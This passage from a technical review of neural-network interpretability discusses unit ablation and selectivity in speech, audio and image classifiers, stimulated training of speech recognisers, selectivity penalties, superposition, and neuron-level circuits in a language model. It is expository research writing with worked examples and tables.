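Kawamura and colleagues removed much smaller sets from their self-supervised audio network. They set to zero the 22 units, out of 36,864, that anger and happiness shared. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed only slightly for the others. Removing 22 random units had smaller effects, spread across the emotions. This supports their claim that class-specific units contribute to recognising their classes, although the random units may have been less active.

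Their music experiment supports this claim only weakly. They removed the 26 units that classical and jazz shared, and they report better accuracy on country and pop. The network had classified every classical and jazz clip correctly beforehand, and they report no loss on either genre. They suggest that the network had relied on these units too much and so misclassified some other music. That may be true, but it is not evidence that the units help the network recognise classical and jazz.

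The perfect starting accuracy may have hidden such a contribution. If the network's probability of "jazz" fell from 0.99 to 0.70 on every jazz clip, its accuracy would still be 100 per cent. Measuring the probabilities would reveal the drop. The collection also has only 100 clips per genre, so a gain of a few points on country could come from a few songs.

Studies of audio-language models, which take in recordings and answer in text, use larger sets and better comparisons. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment* removed units that respond to the same concept in sound and in text. In ten of twelve cases, removing a task's own units harmed that task at a set size too small to harm any unrelated task. In the emotion tests, random sets had to be much larger than the task's own sets to lower accuracy. The paper used only five random sets, but the consistency across cases partly makes up for this.

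*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of removing units sensitive to different emotions. Removing the units for one emotion sharply lowered accuracy on that emotion and had a smaller average effect on the others. The same method selected every set of units, so a general tendency to pick active units can't easily explain the difference.

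However, the outcome can depend on how researchers select the units. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compared sets of units chosen from single languages with sets that combined several. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the best single-language set lowered the study's emotion score by 6.99, while removing the units on which the languages agreed raised it by 0.58. In Audio-Flamingo-3, the agreed units had a strong effect in the expected direction. A failed ablation may therefore reflect the selection method more than a lack of emotion units in the network.

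### The dispute over selective units in image classifiers

All these speech and audio experiments removed sets of units. Studies of image classifiers have also removed units one by one and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity, but their results appear to conflict.

Morcos and colleagues measured damage as the rise in the loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the right answer. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information predicted damage no better. Morcos and colleagues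 concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods which explain networks through such units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the damage from removing a unit shows up in the accuracy on individual classes. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

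The worst-hit of 365 classes will always lose some accuracy by chance, but probably not this much. Each class has 200 test images. Suppose that removing a unit changes the result on a random 10 per cent of images, with as many becoming right as wrong. The worst-hit class would then typically lose six or seven percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy by about 28 per cent on average and removing ten by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy, the result shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that those units are selective.

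Zhou and colleagues call a unit's selectivity a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes in any class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original study, give the correlation as about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. It is negative because a drop counts as a negative number, so removing more selective units tended to do more damage. A correlation of this size accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the units' ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

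A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the unit matters, but it helps predict which class's accuracy will fall most when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to make this prediction from each unit's selectivity for all the classes, using units from three copies of the network, and tested it on units from two others. It predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing among the 365 classes.

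In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed units one by one from two late layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. Surprisingly, in the earlier of AlexNet's two layers, the more selective a unit was, the less damage its removal tended to do (a correlation of −0.43), and removing some of the selective units slightly reduced the loss.

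The rest of the paper's title says that these deletions make the networks classify better, which overstates the evidence. About 2,048 units in that layer were more selective than the median, and removing them reduced the loss in 597 cases, or 29 per cent. The changes were also tiny. In the paper's examples, removing a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051 per cent, and removing an unselective one raised it by 0.293 per cent. Kanda and colleagues tested only the five images in each category that the networks recognised best, so the result may not hold for harder images.

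Removing one of the 597 units typically increased the loss on its preferred category and reduced it on the others. The improvement on the others was expected, because the units were chosen so that removing them lowered the total loss. But the selection didn't require the loss on the preferred category to rise, so that increase suggests the units help with their own category. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once, the networks performed best when a mixture of selective and unselective units remained.

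### Damage to one class or to all of them

Measuring damage separately for each class removes much of the apparent conflict. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units does little damage overall, and Kanda and colleagues found that even units whose removal improved overall performance were useful for their own class.

A 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points in a network with 365 classes, but by 2.3 points in a network with ten. Large damage to single classes could therefore have gone unnoticed in the network that Morcos and colleagues trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This explanation is less convincing for their digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which have only ten classes each, because such damage would be hard to miss.

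Small networks do show both general and class-specific damage. Meyes and colleagues trained one with only 20 and 10 hidden units to recognise digits, and removed the units of the first layer one at a time:

| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Falls of more than 80 points on 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 *rises* by 5.7 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly affects 1 |
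| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 has the clearest role, but unit 12 matters far more to the network because several digits depend on it. The gain from removing unit 3 resembles the gain on country and pop. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training leads the network to misclassify a few examples of one class in exchange for classifying many more of the others correctly.

### Comparing units from different layers

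Another explanation is that the comparison mixes units from different layers. Suppose that two units in the first layer have 0.1 and 0.2 bits of mutual information with the class, and that removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 8 points, respectively. Two units in the second layer have 0.6 and 0.8 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more informative unit matters more within each layer, but across all four units, the more informative ones appear to matter less. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a relationship that holds within each group.

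Amjad and colleagues tested this explanation on fully connected networks trained on three datasets of small images, averaging over at least 35 networks per setting. When they ranked the units of all layers together, removing those with low mutual information hurt performance more than removing random ones. These units came mostly from the first layer, whose general features the second layer depends on. When they ranked each layer separately, removing informative or selective units generally hurt performance more, at least in networks with ReLU units.

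The results were less clear for sigmoid units and for batch normalisation, which makes them harder to apply to Sim's recogniser because it has sigmoid units. His ranking also combined all seven layers, so it doesn't show whether entropy identifies the less important units within a layer. But mixing layers can't explain everything in the image studies, since Kanda and colleagues found their negative correlation within single layers.

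### Units that cover for one another

If several units do the same job, removing one of them may change nothing even though the network uses them all. Suppose that a network recognises a sound as /s/ whenever

$$3h_1 + 3h_2 - 2 > 0$$

and that both activations are 1 on /s/. The score is 4 with both units, 1 with either unit alone, and −2 with neither. Removing either one causes no errors, while removing both makes the network miss every /s/. If $D$ is the damage from a removal, we can test for this by calculating

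$$D(1,2) - D(1) - D(2)$$

A positive result means each unit can compensate for the loss of the other. Meyes and colleagues ran this kind of test on their digit network and found that removing two units often did more damage than the sum of the two single removals. The units needn't carry the same information. In the example, one could respond to hiss and the other to the lack of voicing, as long as either is enough to recognise /s/.

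An experiment with dropout, which switches off random units during training, also supports this explanation. Zhou and colleagues used it to switch off half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each step. The trained network was only 2 per cent less accurate than the original, but removing any single unit from that layer reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class far less than it had in the original. The layer was still useful, so the smaller drop probably means that its function had become spread across more units.

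Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units from a 500-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network before the network could no longer classify. Yet 100 of those 250 units were enough for full accuracy. They infer that the layer is highly redundant, but they didn't directly measure how much information its units shared.

Low selectivity can also be misleading, because an unselective unit may still matter to the network. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, two units are each on or off at random, and the class depends on whether they differ. Neither unit carries any information about the class by itself, yet removing either would reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

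In speech, redundancy remains largely untested. Sim, Lin and colleagues, and Kawamura and colleagues removed sets of units but didn't compare the damage with the damage from removing parts of each set. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a random fifth of the units can reveal gender about as well as the top fifth. This suggests redundancy, but it concerns what a separate classifier can read. The later layers of a trained network have fixed weights. If those layers get gender from particular units, removing the units can't make the layers use others instead, even if the others contain the same information. This would explain how gender can be readable from many units in some networks while erasing a selected set does so much damage in Lin and colleagues' model.

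### Classes and features

The effect of removing a selective unit may also depend on what the unit is selective for. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for the classes that the network had to name, and caution that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently. Amjad and colleagues cite a study by Ukita in which removing filters selective for edge orientation from the early layers of image classifiers did more damage than removing unselective ones. Edges can help a network identify many different classes.

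A similar distinction applies to speech. The sound /s/ is nearly one of the output classes of a phone recogniser, whereas gender only helps a speaker recogniser narrow down the answer, so removing units that respond to gender could affect half the speakers at once. This might be why erasing gender units has such large effects, but testing it would require removing the same kinds of units from networks that differ only in their task.

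None of these experiments can show that a network *needs* selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that single-unit ablation only tests whether selectivity matters in a network that has already learned it. A network that relies on its /s/ units might have learned to recognise /s/ equally well if training had not produced them. To find out, researchers have to change the units' selectivity during training.

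## Changing units' sensitivity during training

Researchers change how sensitive a network's units are by adding to the training loss a penalty that is high when the units don't respond as intended. Speech researchers have used such penalties to make recognisers' units easier to interpret, and the recognisers made slightly fewer errors. Image researchers have used them to test whether a classifier needs selective units, and some classifiers did better with less selective ones. These results may not conflict, because the penalties differ in what they change.

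### A position on a grid for every phone

The units in an ordinary hidden layer have no particular order. If we swap two units along with all their weights, the outputs stay the same. Tan, Sim and Gales (2015), in *Improving the interpretability of deep neural networks with stimulated learning*, imposed an order by arranging each layer's units in a two-dimensional grid and training the network so that each phone activated its own region. (Sim's SCAN, by contrast, puts units on a map only after training.)

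Wu, Karanasou and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulated Deep Neural Network for Speech Recognition*, applied the method to large-vocabulary speech recognisers. Their networks had five hidden layers, each with 1,024 units arranged in a 32-by-32 grid. To give every phone a position, they averaged its acoustic features over the training data and ran t-SNE on the averages, so phones that sound alike usually ended up close together. They then scaled the positions to fit a square with sides of length 1.

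If the current frame belongs to phone $p$, at position $s_p$, the target for unit $i$, at position $s_i$, is

$$g_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert s_i-s_p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert s_j-s_p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function centred on the phone. With their variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.1, a unit's target is 0.29 of the peak at a distance of 0.5 and about 0.007 of the peak at a distance of 1.

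The method compares these targets with each unit's share of the layer's activity:

$$\bar h_i = \frac{h_i\,\beta_i}{\sum_j h_j\,\beta_j}, \qquad \beta_i = \sqrt{\sum_k w_{ik}^2}$$

The factor $\beta_i$ measures the overall size of the unit's outgoing weights. Without it, a unit could match its target by being active while having almost no effect on the next layer. The full training criterion adds a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another, to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

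$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{L} + \eta\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_l\sum_i g_i \log\frac{g_i}{\bar h_i}$$

The sums run over all $T$ frames, all hidden layers $l$ and all units $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a layer of three units with targets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0 if the shares match the targets, 0.20 if all three shares are equal, and 0.90 if they are in reverse order. Doubling every activation doesn't change the shares, so the divergence stays the same.

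Each phone's target region is broad and overlaps with many others. Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018) note in *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning* that with a variance of 0.1, about 322 of the 1,024 units are within one standard deviation of a phone's position. One set of their experiments used 46 English phones, so an average unit could be that close to as many as 14 of them. Even a unit 0.2 away from a phone's position gets 82 per cent of the phone's peak target. The method therefore produces a gradual change across the grid from one kind of sound to another, rather than separate units for /s/ and /z/.

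Wu, Karanasou and colleagues show a picture of the first hidden layer on a frame of /ay/, with a bright area around the position of /ay/. This mainly confirms that training reduced the penalty. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that the regions matter. When they suppressed the activations in one region, accuracy fell more on the corresponding phone than on others, so the later layers must have been using that region. The layout didn't reduce the network's classification accuracy.

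### Fewer word errors

The word error rates in 2016 were slightly lower with the penalty than without it:

| Word error rate (%) | Ordinary network | Stimulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Broadcast news, after sequence training | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Javanese telephone calls | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| Javanese telephone calls, after sequence training | 58.5 | 57.6 |

Sequence training is a further stage that reduces errors over whole utterances instead of frame by frame. The Javanese network had positions for letters rather than phones, so the method doesn't need phone labels.

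The first gain in each language is probably slightly overstated, because Wu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and chose the best one on the same recordings they used to measure the gain. In Javanese, the strongest penalty gave an error rate of 60.6 per cent, slightly worse than no penalty. But on a second set of broadcasts, which they did not use to choose the penalty, the error rate still fell from 10.7 to 10.3 per cent.

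The 2018 experiments make it unlikely that the improvement is luck. Wu and colleagues tested recognisers for eight languages, including Pashto, Igbo and Georgian. Each recogniser combined four acoustic models, only two of which had the penalty. The error rate fell in all eight languages, by between 0.2 and 0.5 points. If the penalty made no difference and the languages were independent, the chance of all eight improving would be about 1 in 256.

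The penalty probably produces this gain by reducing overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. Wu (2018) reports in his thesis, *Structured Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, that the penalties lowered the loss on held-out speech. Other methods, such as dropout, can also reduce overfitting without making any unit easier to interpret. On the test set of read newspaper text, stimulated training and dropout both had error rates of 10.0 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the ordinary network.

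A clearer layout also doesn't always mean better recognition. As the penalty became stronger, the activations on held-out speech matched their targets more closely, but the error rate on the development set of read newspaper text first fell and then rose:

| Penalty strength $\eta$ | None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (%) | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 10.6 |

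Someone who wanted the most readable network would therefore have to accept more errors.

### How much the phone targets contribute

Stimulated training makes neighbouring units behave alike, and it also gives every hidden layer information about the correct phone. Either could account for the gain. The 2018 paper includes a penalty that does only the first, which makes it possible to separate them. For a unit in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, this smoothness penalty is

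$$\Big(h_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{8 neighbours}} h\Big)^2$$

This penalty is zero when a unit's activation equals the average activation of its eight neighbours, and it needs no labels. The paper also tests another penalty, which uses the same phone targets as stimulated training but measures the mismatch by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the list of activations and the list of targets.

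| Word error rate (%) | Ordinary | Smoothness only | Phone targets, cosine | Phone targets, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news, development set | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Broadcast news, test set | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Javanese | 58.2 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| Read newspaper text, development set | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Read newspaper text, test set | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

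(The ordinary broadcast-news network is slightly better here than in the 2016 paper, which reduces the gain on the development set from 0.8 to 0.6 points.)

Smoothness alone gives half of the gain on the broadcast-news development set, none of it on the test set, and about a third of it in Javanese. The differences on read text are too small to divide up. Phone targets seem to help much more when the penalty is a divergence than when it is a cosine. The cosine penalty also uses phone targets, but it does about as well as smoothness alone on broadcast news and Javanese.

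One possible explanation is that the two measures treat nearly inactive units differently. Take the three units with targets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 again, and suppose their shares are 0.65, 0.349 and 0.001. The cosine similarity is a nearly perfect 0.99. The divergence is 0.37, worse than if all three units were equally active, because the third unit's share is a hundredth of its target. The divergence may help by keeping more units in use on every frame.

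Scrambling the phones' positions on the grid would test whether their layout affects the word error rate. Each phone would still have its own region, but phones that sound alike would no longer be neighbours. If the error rate stayed the same, the benefit would come from giving the hidden layers phone labels, and arranging the phones by sound would only help people read the grid.

### Adapting neighbouring units together

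The arrangement has one practical use, which is in adapting a recogniser to a new speaker. A standard method multiplies each hidden unit's activation by a speaker-specific factor, which requires 5,120 factors in these networks. In their 2016 experiments, Wu and colleagues estimated these factors from a single utterance of about 11 seconds, or some 1,100 frames, using only the recogniser's own first transcript as a guide. With so little data, many of the factors will be poorly estimated.

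Their remedy was to penalise differences between the adapted outputs of neighbouring units, mostly those within a few grid positions of each other. This makes sense only if neighbouring units serve similar functions.

| Word error rate on broadcast news (%) | No adaptation | Separate factors | Factors smoothed over neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Stimulated network | 11.9 | 11.6 | 11.4 |

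Smoothing helped only the stimulated network. It cancelled the benefit of adaptation in the ordinary network, where a unit's neighbours on the grid are arbitrary. A second set of broadcasts showed the same pattern, with 10.8 per cent after smoothing in the ordinary network and 9.9 per cent in the stimulated one.

This is stronger evidence for the layout than a picture of one frame, because adaptation wasn't part of the original training. It supports the claim that neighbouring units work alike. It doesn't show that each region represents a phone, because a network trained with the smoothness penalty alone would also have similar neighbours and might benefit just as much.

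### Training classifiers to be less selective

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos put the class selectivity index directly into the loss of image classifiers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u} \mathrm{SI}_u$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability. The second contains the index $\mathrm{SI}$, averaged over the $U_l$ units of each layer and then over $L$ layers. A negative $\alpha$ makes units less selective, and a positive one more selective. The formula leaves out the output layer, whose units must be selective for the network to classify anything.

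Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and both ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies of each network for each setting.

| Network | Average index | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | falls from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent |
| ResNet18 | falls from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | falls by a factor of 2.5 | no change |
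| ResNet20 | falls by a factor of 20 | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16 | falls by a factor of 5 | falls by 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | falls by a factor of 10 | falls by about 1 point |

A unit with an index of 0.35 is about twice as active on its preferred class as on the others. Lowering the index to 0.12 reduces this ratio to about 1.3, but ResNet18 remained as accurate as before.

Making units *more* selective reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest strength tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent at $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet20, the positive penalty also left more units permanently inactive, which could have explained the drop in accuracy. But accuracy still fell sharply when Leavitt and Morcos used an activation function that prevents this.

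A network could also reduce the index without becoming less selective, by moving the selectivity from single units into weighted combinations of them. To test for this, the researchers searched each layer for the set of combinations with the highest possible index. Averaged over layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty became stronger, so the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every penalty strength, so these layers apparently kept selective combinations even when their single units were unselective.

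The experiments are good evidence that these classifiers don't need highly class-selective units in their hidden layers. They are weaker evidence that the selectivity that ordinary training produces is harmful, since lowering it improved only one of the three networks. The effect also depends on which layers are penalised. Penalising selectivity in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse.

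### Selectivity early in training

It is odd that ordinary training produces so many selective units if a classifier can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that most of these units are left over from the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They trained ResNet-50, a larger network with four groups of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Selectivity rose sharply in every group during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

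Removing the most selective units from the first three groups also did more damage early in training than later, though the effect was weaker in the second group. Even early on, removing random units from these groups did more damage than removing the selective ones. In the last group, which is next to the output, the selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three groups at different times, with $\alpha = -20$:

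| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start | Accuracy much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| For the first four epochs only | Accuracy recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5 onwards | Accuracy close to that of an ordinary network |

They conclude that selective units are necessary during a critical period at the start of training. The network in the second row of the table missed this period and still caught up, which is evidence that selective units aren't necessary then. Early selectivity seems to make training faster or easier, but a network can apparently recover from lacking it.

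With $\alpha = -20$, the penalty was also about as large as the classification loss at the start of training. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and an average index of 0.35 adds another 7. For the first epoch, the penalty may therefore have affected training as much as the classification loss did, and any unrelated penalty of the same size might have done similar damage. With $\alpha = -1$, starting the penalty at the beginning rather than at epoch 5 made little difference. Applying an unrelated penalty of the same size from the start would help show whether selectivity itself matters.

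Ranadive and colleagues also tried increasing selectivity in the early epochs, at several strengths and even for a single epoch, and accuracy was lower every time. It is still unclear why early selectivity helps. They found that early and late layers have similar activations at this stage, and speculate that the late layers reuse simple class-selective features from the early ones as a shortcut until the network learns something better.

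### Why the speech and image results can both be right

Each target in stimulated training is so broad that a unit at the position of /s/ should also be fairly active on all the phones nearby. A unit active on /s/ alone would have almost no share of the activity on those other phones, and the divergence would penalise it heavily. Stimulated training could therefore make units less selective in a network where they were already very selective. Calculating the class selectivity index for phones in an ordinary and a stimulated network would show whether the units became more or less selective.

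The attributes also differ in how broad they are. The broadcast-news network has about 6,000 outputs, which represent phones in particular contexts. There are about 130 outputs for each of the 46 phones, so a region for /s/ helps with many outputs. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity for the output classes themselves. In an image classifier, the closest equivalent to a phone region would be a region for dogs of all breeds, and their results don't show whether such a region would help or harm.

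The studies agree fairly well where they can be compared. A mild penalty improved both the speech recognisers and ResNet18, while a strong one harmed them. A mild penalty of either kind may help mainly by reducing overfitting, and the exact pattern of responses may matter less. To test the disagreement directly, researchers could train a speech recogniser with Leavitt and Morcos's penalty, using phones as the classes, and see whether it makes more word errors as its units become less selective.

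### What an imposed layout reveals about ordinary networks

Pictures of stimulated and ordinary networks can suggest a bigger difference than they prove. On the same frame of /ay/, the stimulated grid has a bright area and the ordinary grid looks random. But the ordinary grid would look random even if its units were equally sensitive to phones, because their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the stimulated network's units along with their weights would make its picture look just as random, without changing any unit's sensitivity or the network's outputs. For a fairer comparison, we could rearrange the ordinary network's units to match the phone positions as closely as possible, then test that arrangement on new recordings.

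Wu describes stimulated training as a way to induce an interpretation during training instead of deciphering a finished "black box". This is useful to someone building a recogniser, who can decide in advance what the regions should represent. It doesn't help explain an existing network, such as HuBERT, because retraining it with a penalty would produce a different network.

Success with phones also does not show that a network would naturally organise itself by phone. The 2018 paper points out that regions could equally represent types of noise or differences between speakers. If a grid organised by noise type worked as well as one organised by phone, neither result would show which layout an ordinary network resembles.

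The image experiments have the same limitation in reverse. Even if a retrained classifier can work without selective units, an ordinary classifier may still depend on its selective units, as Zhou and colleagues' network depended on its bed unit.

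## Single units compared with directions in activation space

The scores, labels and ablations described so far apply to single units or sets of units. But a layer can represent an attribute clearly without a unit for it, because the next layer computes weighted sums of units. If we plot each frame's activations as a point, with one axis per unit, every weighted sum corresponds to a direction in this activation space, and a single unit is a direction along an axis.

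### Two attributes at 45 degrees to two units

Let $v$ be 1 for a voiced phone and 0 otherwise, let $g$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and suppose that a layer has two units:

$$h_1 = \frac{v+g}{2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{1+v-g}{2}$$

| Frame | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | $h_1+h_2-0.5$ | $h_1-h_2+0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, unvoiced | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, voiced | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman, unvoiced | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
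| Woman, voiced | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Voicing moves the point along one diagonal, at 45 degrees to the axes, and gender moves it along the other. Each unit responds to both attributes, like the earlier pair of units that mixed the current phone with the previous one. If the four kinds of frame are equally common, each unit has a class selectivity index of 0.5 for both voicing and gender, and the best threshold on either unit identifies voicing correctly only 75 per cent of the time. The two weighted sums in the last columns identify voicing and gender without error. The next layer can form these sums as easily as it could use a dedicated voicing unit, so scoring only single units would greatly underestimate how well the current layer separates the attributes.

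Speech models have consistent directions for phonetic features. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (2026) tested the kind of phone arithmetic in its title, which Choi and colleagues also used. On TIMIT, the arithmetic worked 94 per cent of the time in HuBERT's last layer, 92 per cent in WavLM's last layer and 61 per cent in a middle layer of wav2vec 2.0. With MFCCs, a standard compact description of the sound spectrum, the figure was 19 per cent. These results don't show whether single units encode phonetic features, because rotating the whole activation space would leave the sums and the angles between them unchanged.

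### More features than units

The example above has as many attributes as units, but under the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions, and a layer can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has units. Any further features must overlap with others and interfere with them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that networks use nonlinear functions to handle this interference.

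For example, four units can represent six sounds if each sound activates a different pair:

| Sound | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /s/ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Laughter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Barking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| /n/ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slammed door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Singing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can detect /s/ by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_A + h_B - 1)$, which is 1 for /s/ and 0 for each of the other five sounds. Unit A responds to /s/, laughter and barking, which have little in common. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Someone who studied unit A using only TIMIT, which has no barking, might reasonably call it an /s/ unit. But removing it would also damage the network's ability to recognise laughter and barking.

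This code works only when the sounds rarely occur together. Simultaneous laughter and a slammed door would activate all four units, and the detector would wrongly detect an /s/. The code therefore suits rare sounds better than attributes such as gender, which every frame of speech has. If sounds coincided rarely enough, a layer of 3,072 units could use about 4.7 million pairs.

A unit can have several preferences without superposition. The directions for its attributes may lie at an angle to the axes, as those for voicing and gender do in the first example. The unit may also respond to an unlabelled property that its preferred sounds share, such as hiss.

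### Are units better than random directions?

If units had no special status, random weighted sums of them should be just as easy to interpret. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activate single units with those that most activate random directions. They found no difference in how meaningful the two sets looked, and concluded that the activation space, rather than the individual units, holds most of the meaning. However, a pattern in a few top images is weak evidence of how a direction responds to other images, as with Bolukbasi and colleagues' top sentences.

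Bau and colleagues tested the same idea over a whole collection of images. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation $Q$ to their activations $f(x)$. Each new coordinate was then a weighted sum of all 256 units. If $g$ is the rest of the network, it can produce exactly the same output by first undoing the rotation:

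$$g\big(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\big) = g\big(f(x)\big)$$

The rotation therefore lost no information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one coordinate fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations caused smaller falls.

A later version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also retrained the layers above the rotation. This raised accuracy from 50.3 to 51.7 per cent, almost the same as the 51.9 per cent from retraining without a rotation. The paper gives a likely explanation for the earlier result. The top images for one rotated coordinate looked like a consistent set of heads, but across the whole collection the coordinate overlapped less with heads than the best single unit did.

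This is good evidence that units in these networks are easier to interpret than typical directions, but not that they are the best directions. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random direction usually gives any one unit a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly all the units. A carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit.

The advantage of single units over other directions also depends on training. Batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of interpretable units in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. The 2017 paper suggests that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This would also fit Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation makes units less selective but more informative.

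### Tracing language models through their units

Researchers who trace computation in language models have often avoided single units because they expected them to be too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this was premature. They studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, for instance by continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that produces this behaviour, and tested each candidate by replacing all activations outside it with their averages:

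$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average margin by which the correct verb's score exceeds the wrong one's. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged. If their margins are 4, 3.6 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. In a second test, they averaged only the circuit, which should remove the preference for the correct verb.

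About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 units in the first feed-forward layers did almost perfectly on both tests. Circuits of learned features, the usual alternative to units, were no smaller. When Arora and colleagues used the outputs of the second feed-forward layers instead of first-layer units, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. Those outputs are weighted sums of the same activations, so the comparison resembles the rotation experiment. First-layer units probably allow smaller circuits because an activation function acts on each one separately, which also favoured recording them in speech models.

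Arora and colleagues selected the 200 units by their estimated effect on the output, so the units matter for agreement, but each may also respond to much besides grammatical number. The selection also depended on a better method of estimating that effect.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 units and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. Across 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is strong evidence that a single unit can have a large and understandable effect. But choosing the 23 by hand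 leaves out 234 others, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### Learning directions with a sparse autoencoder

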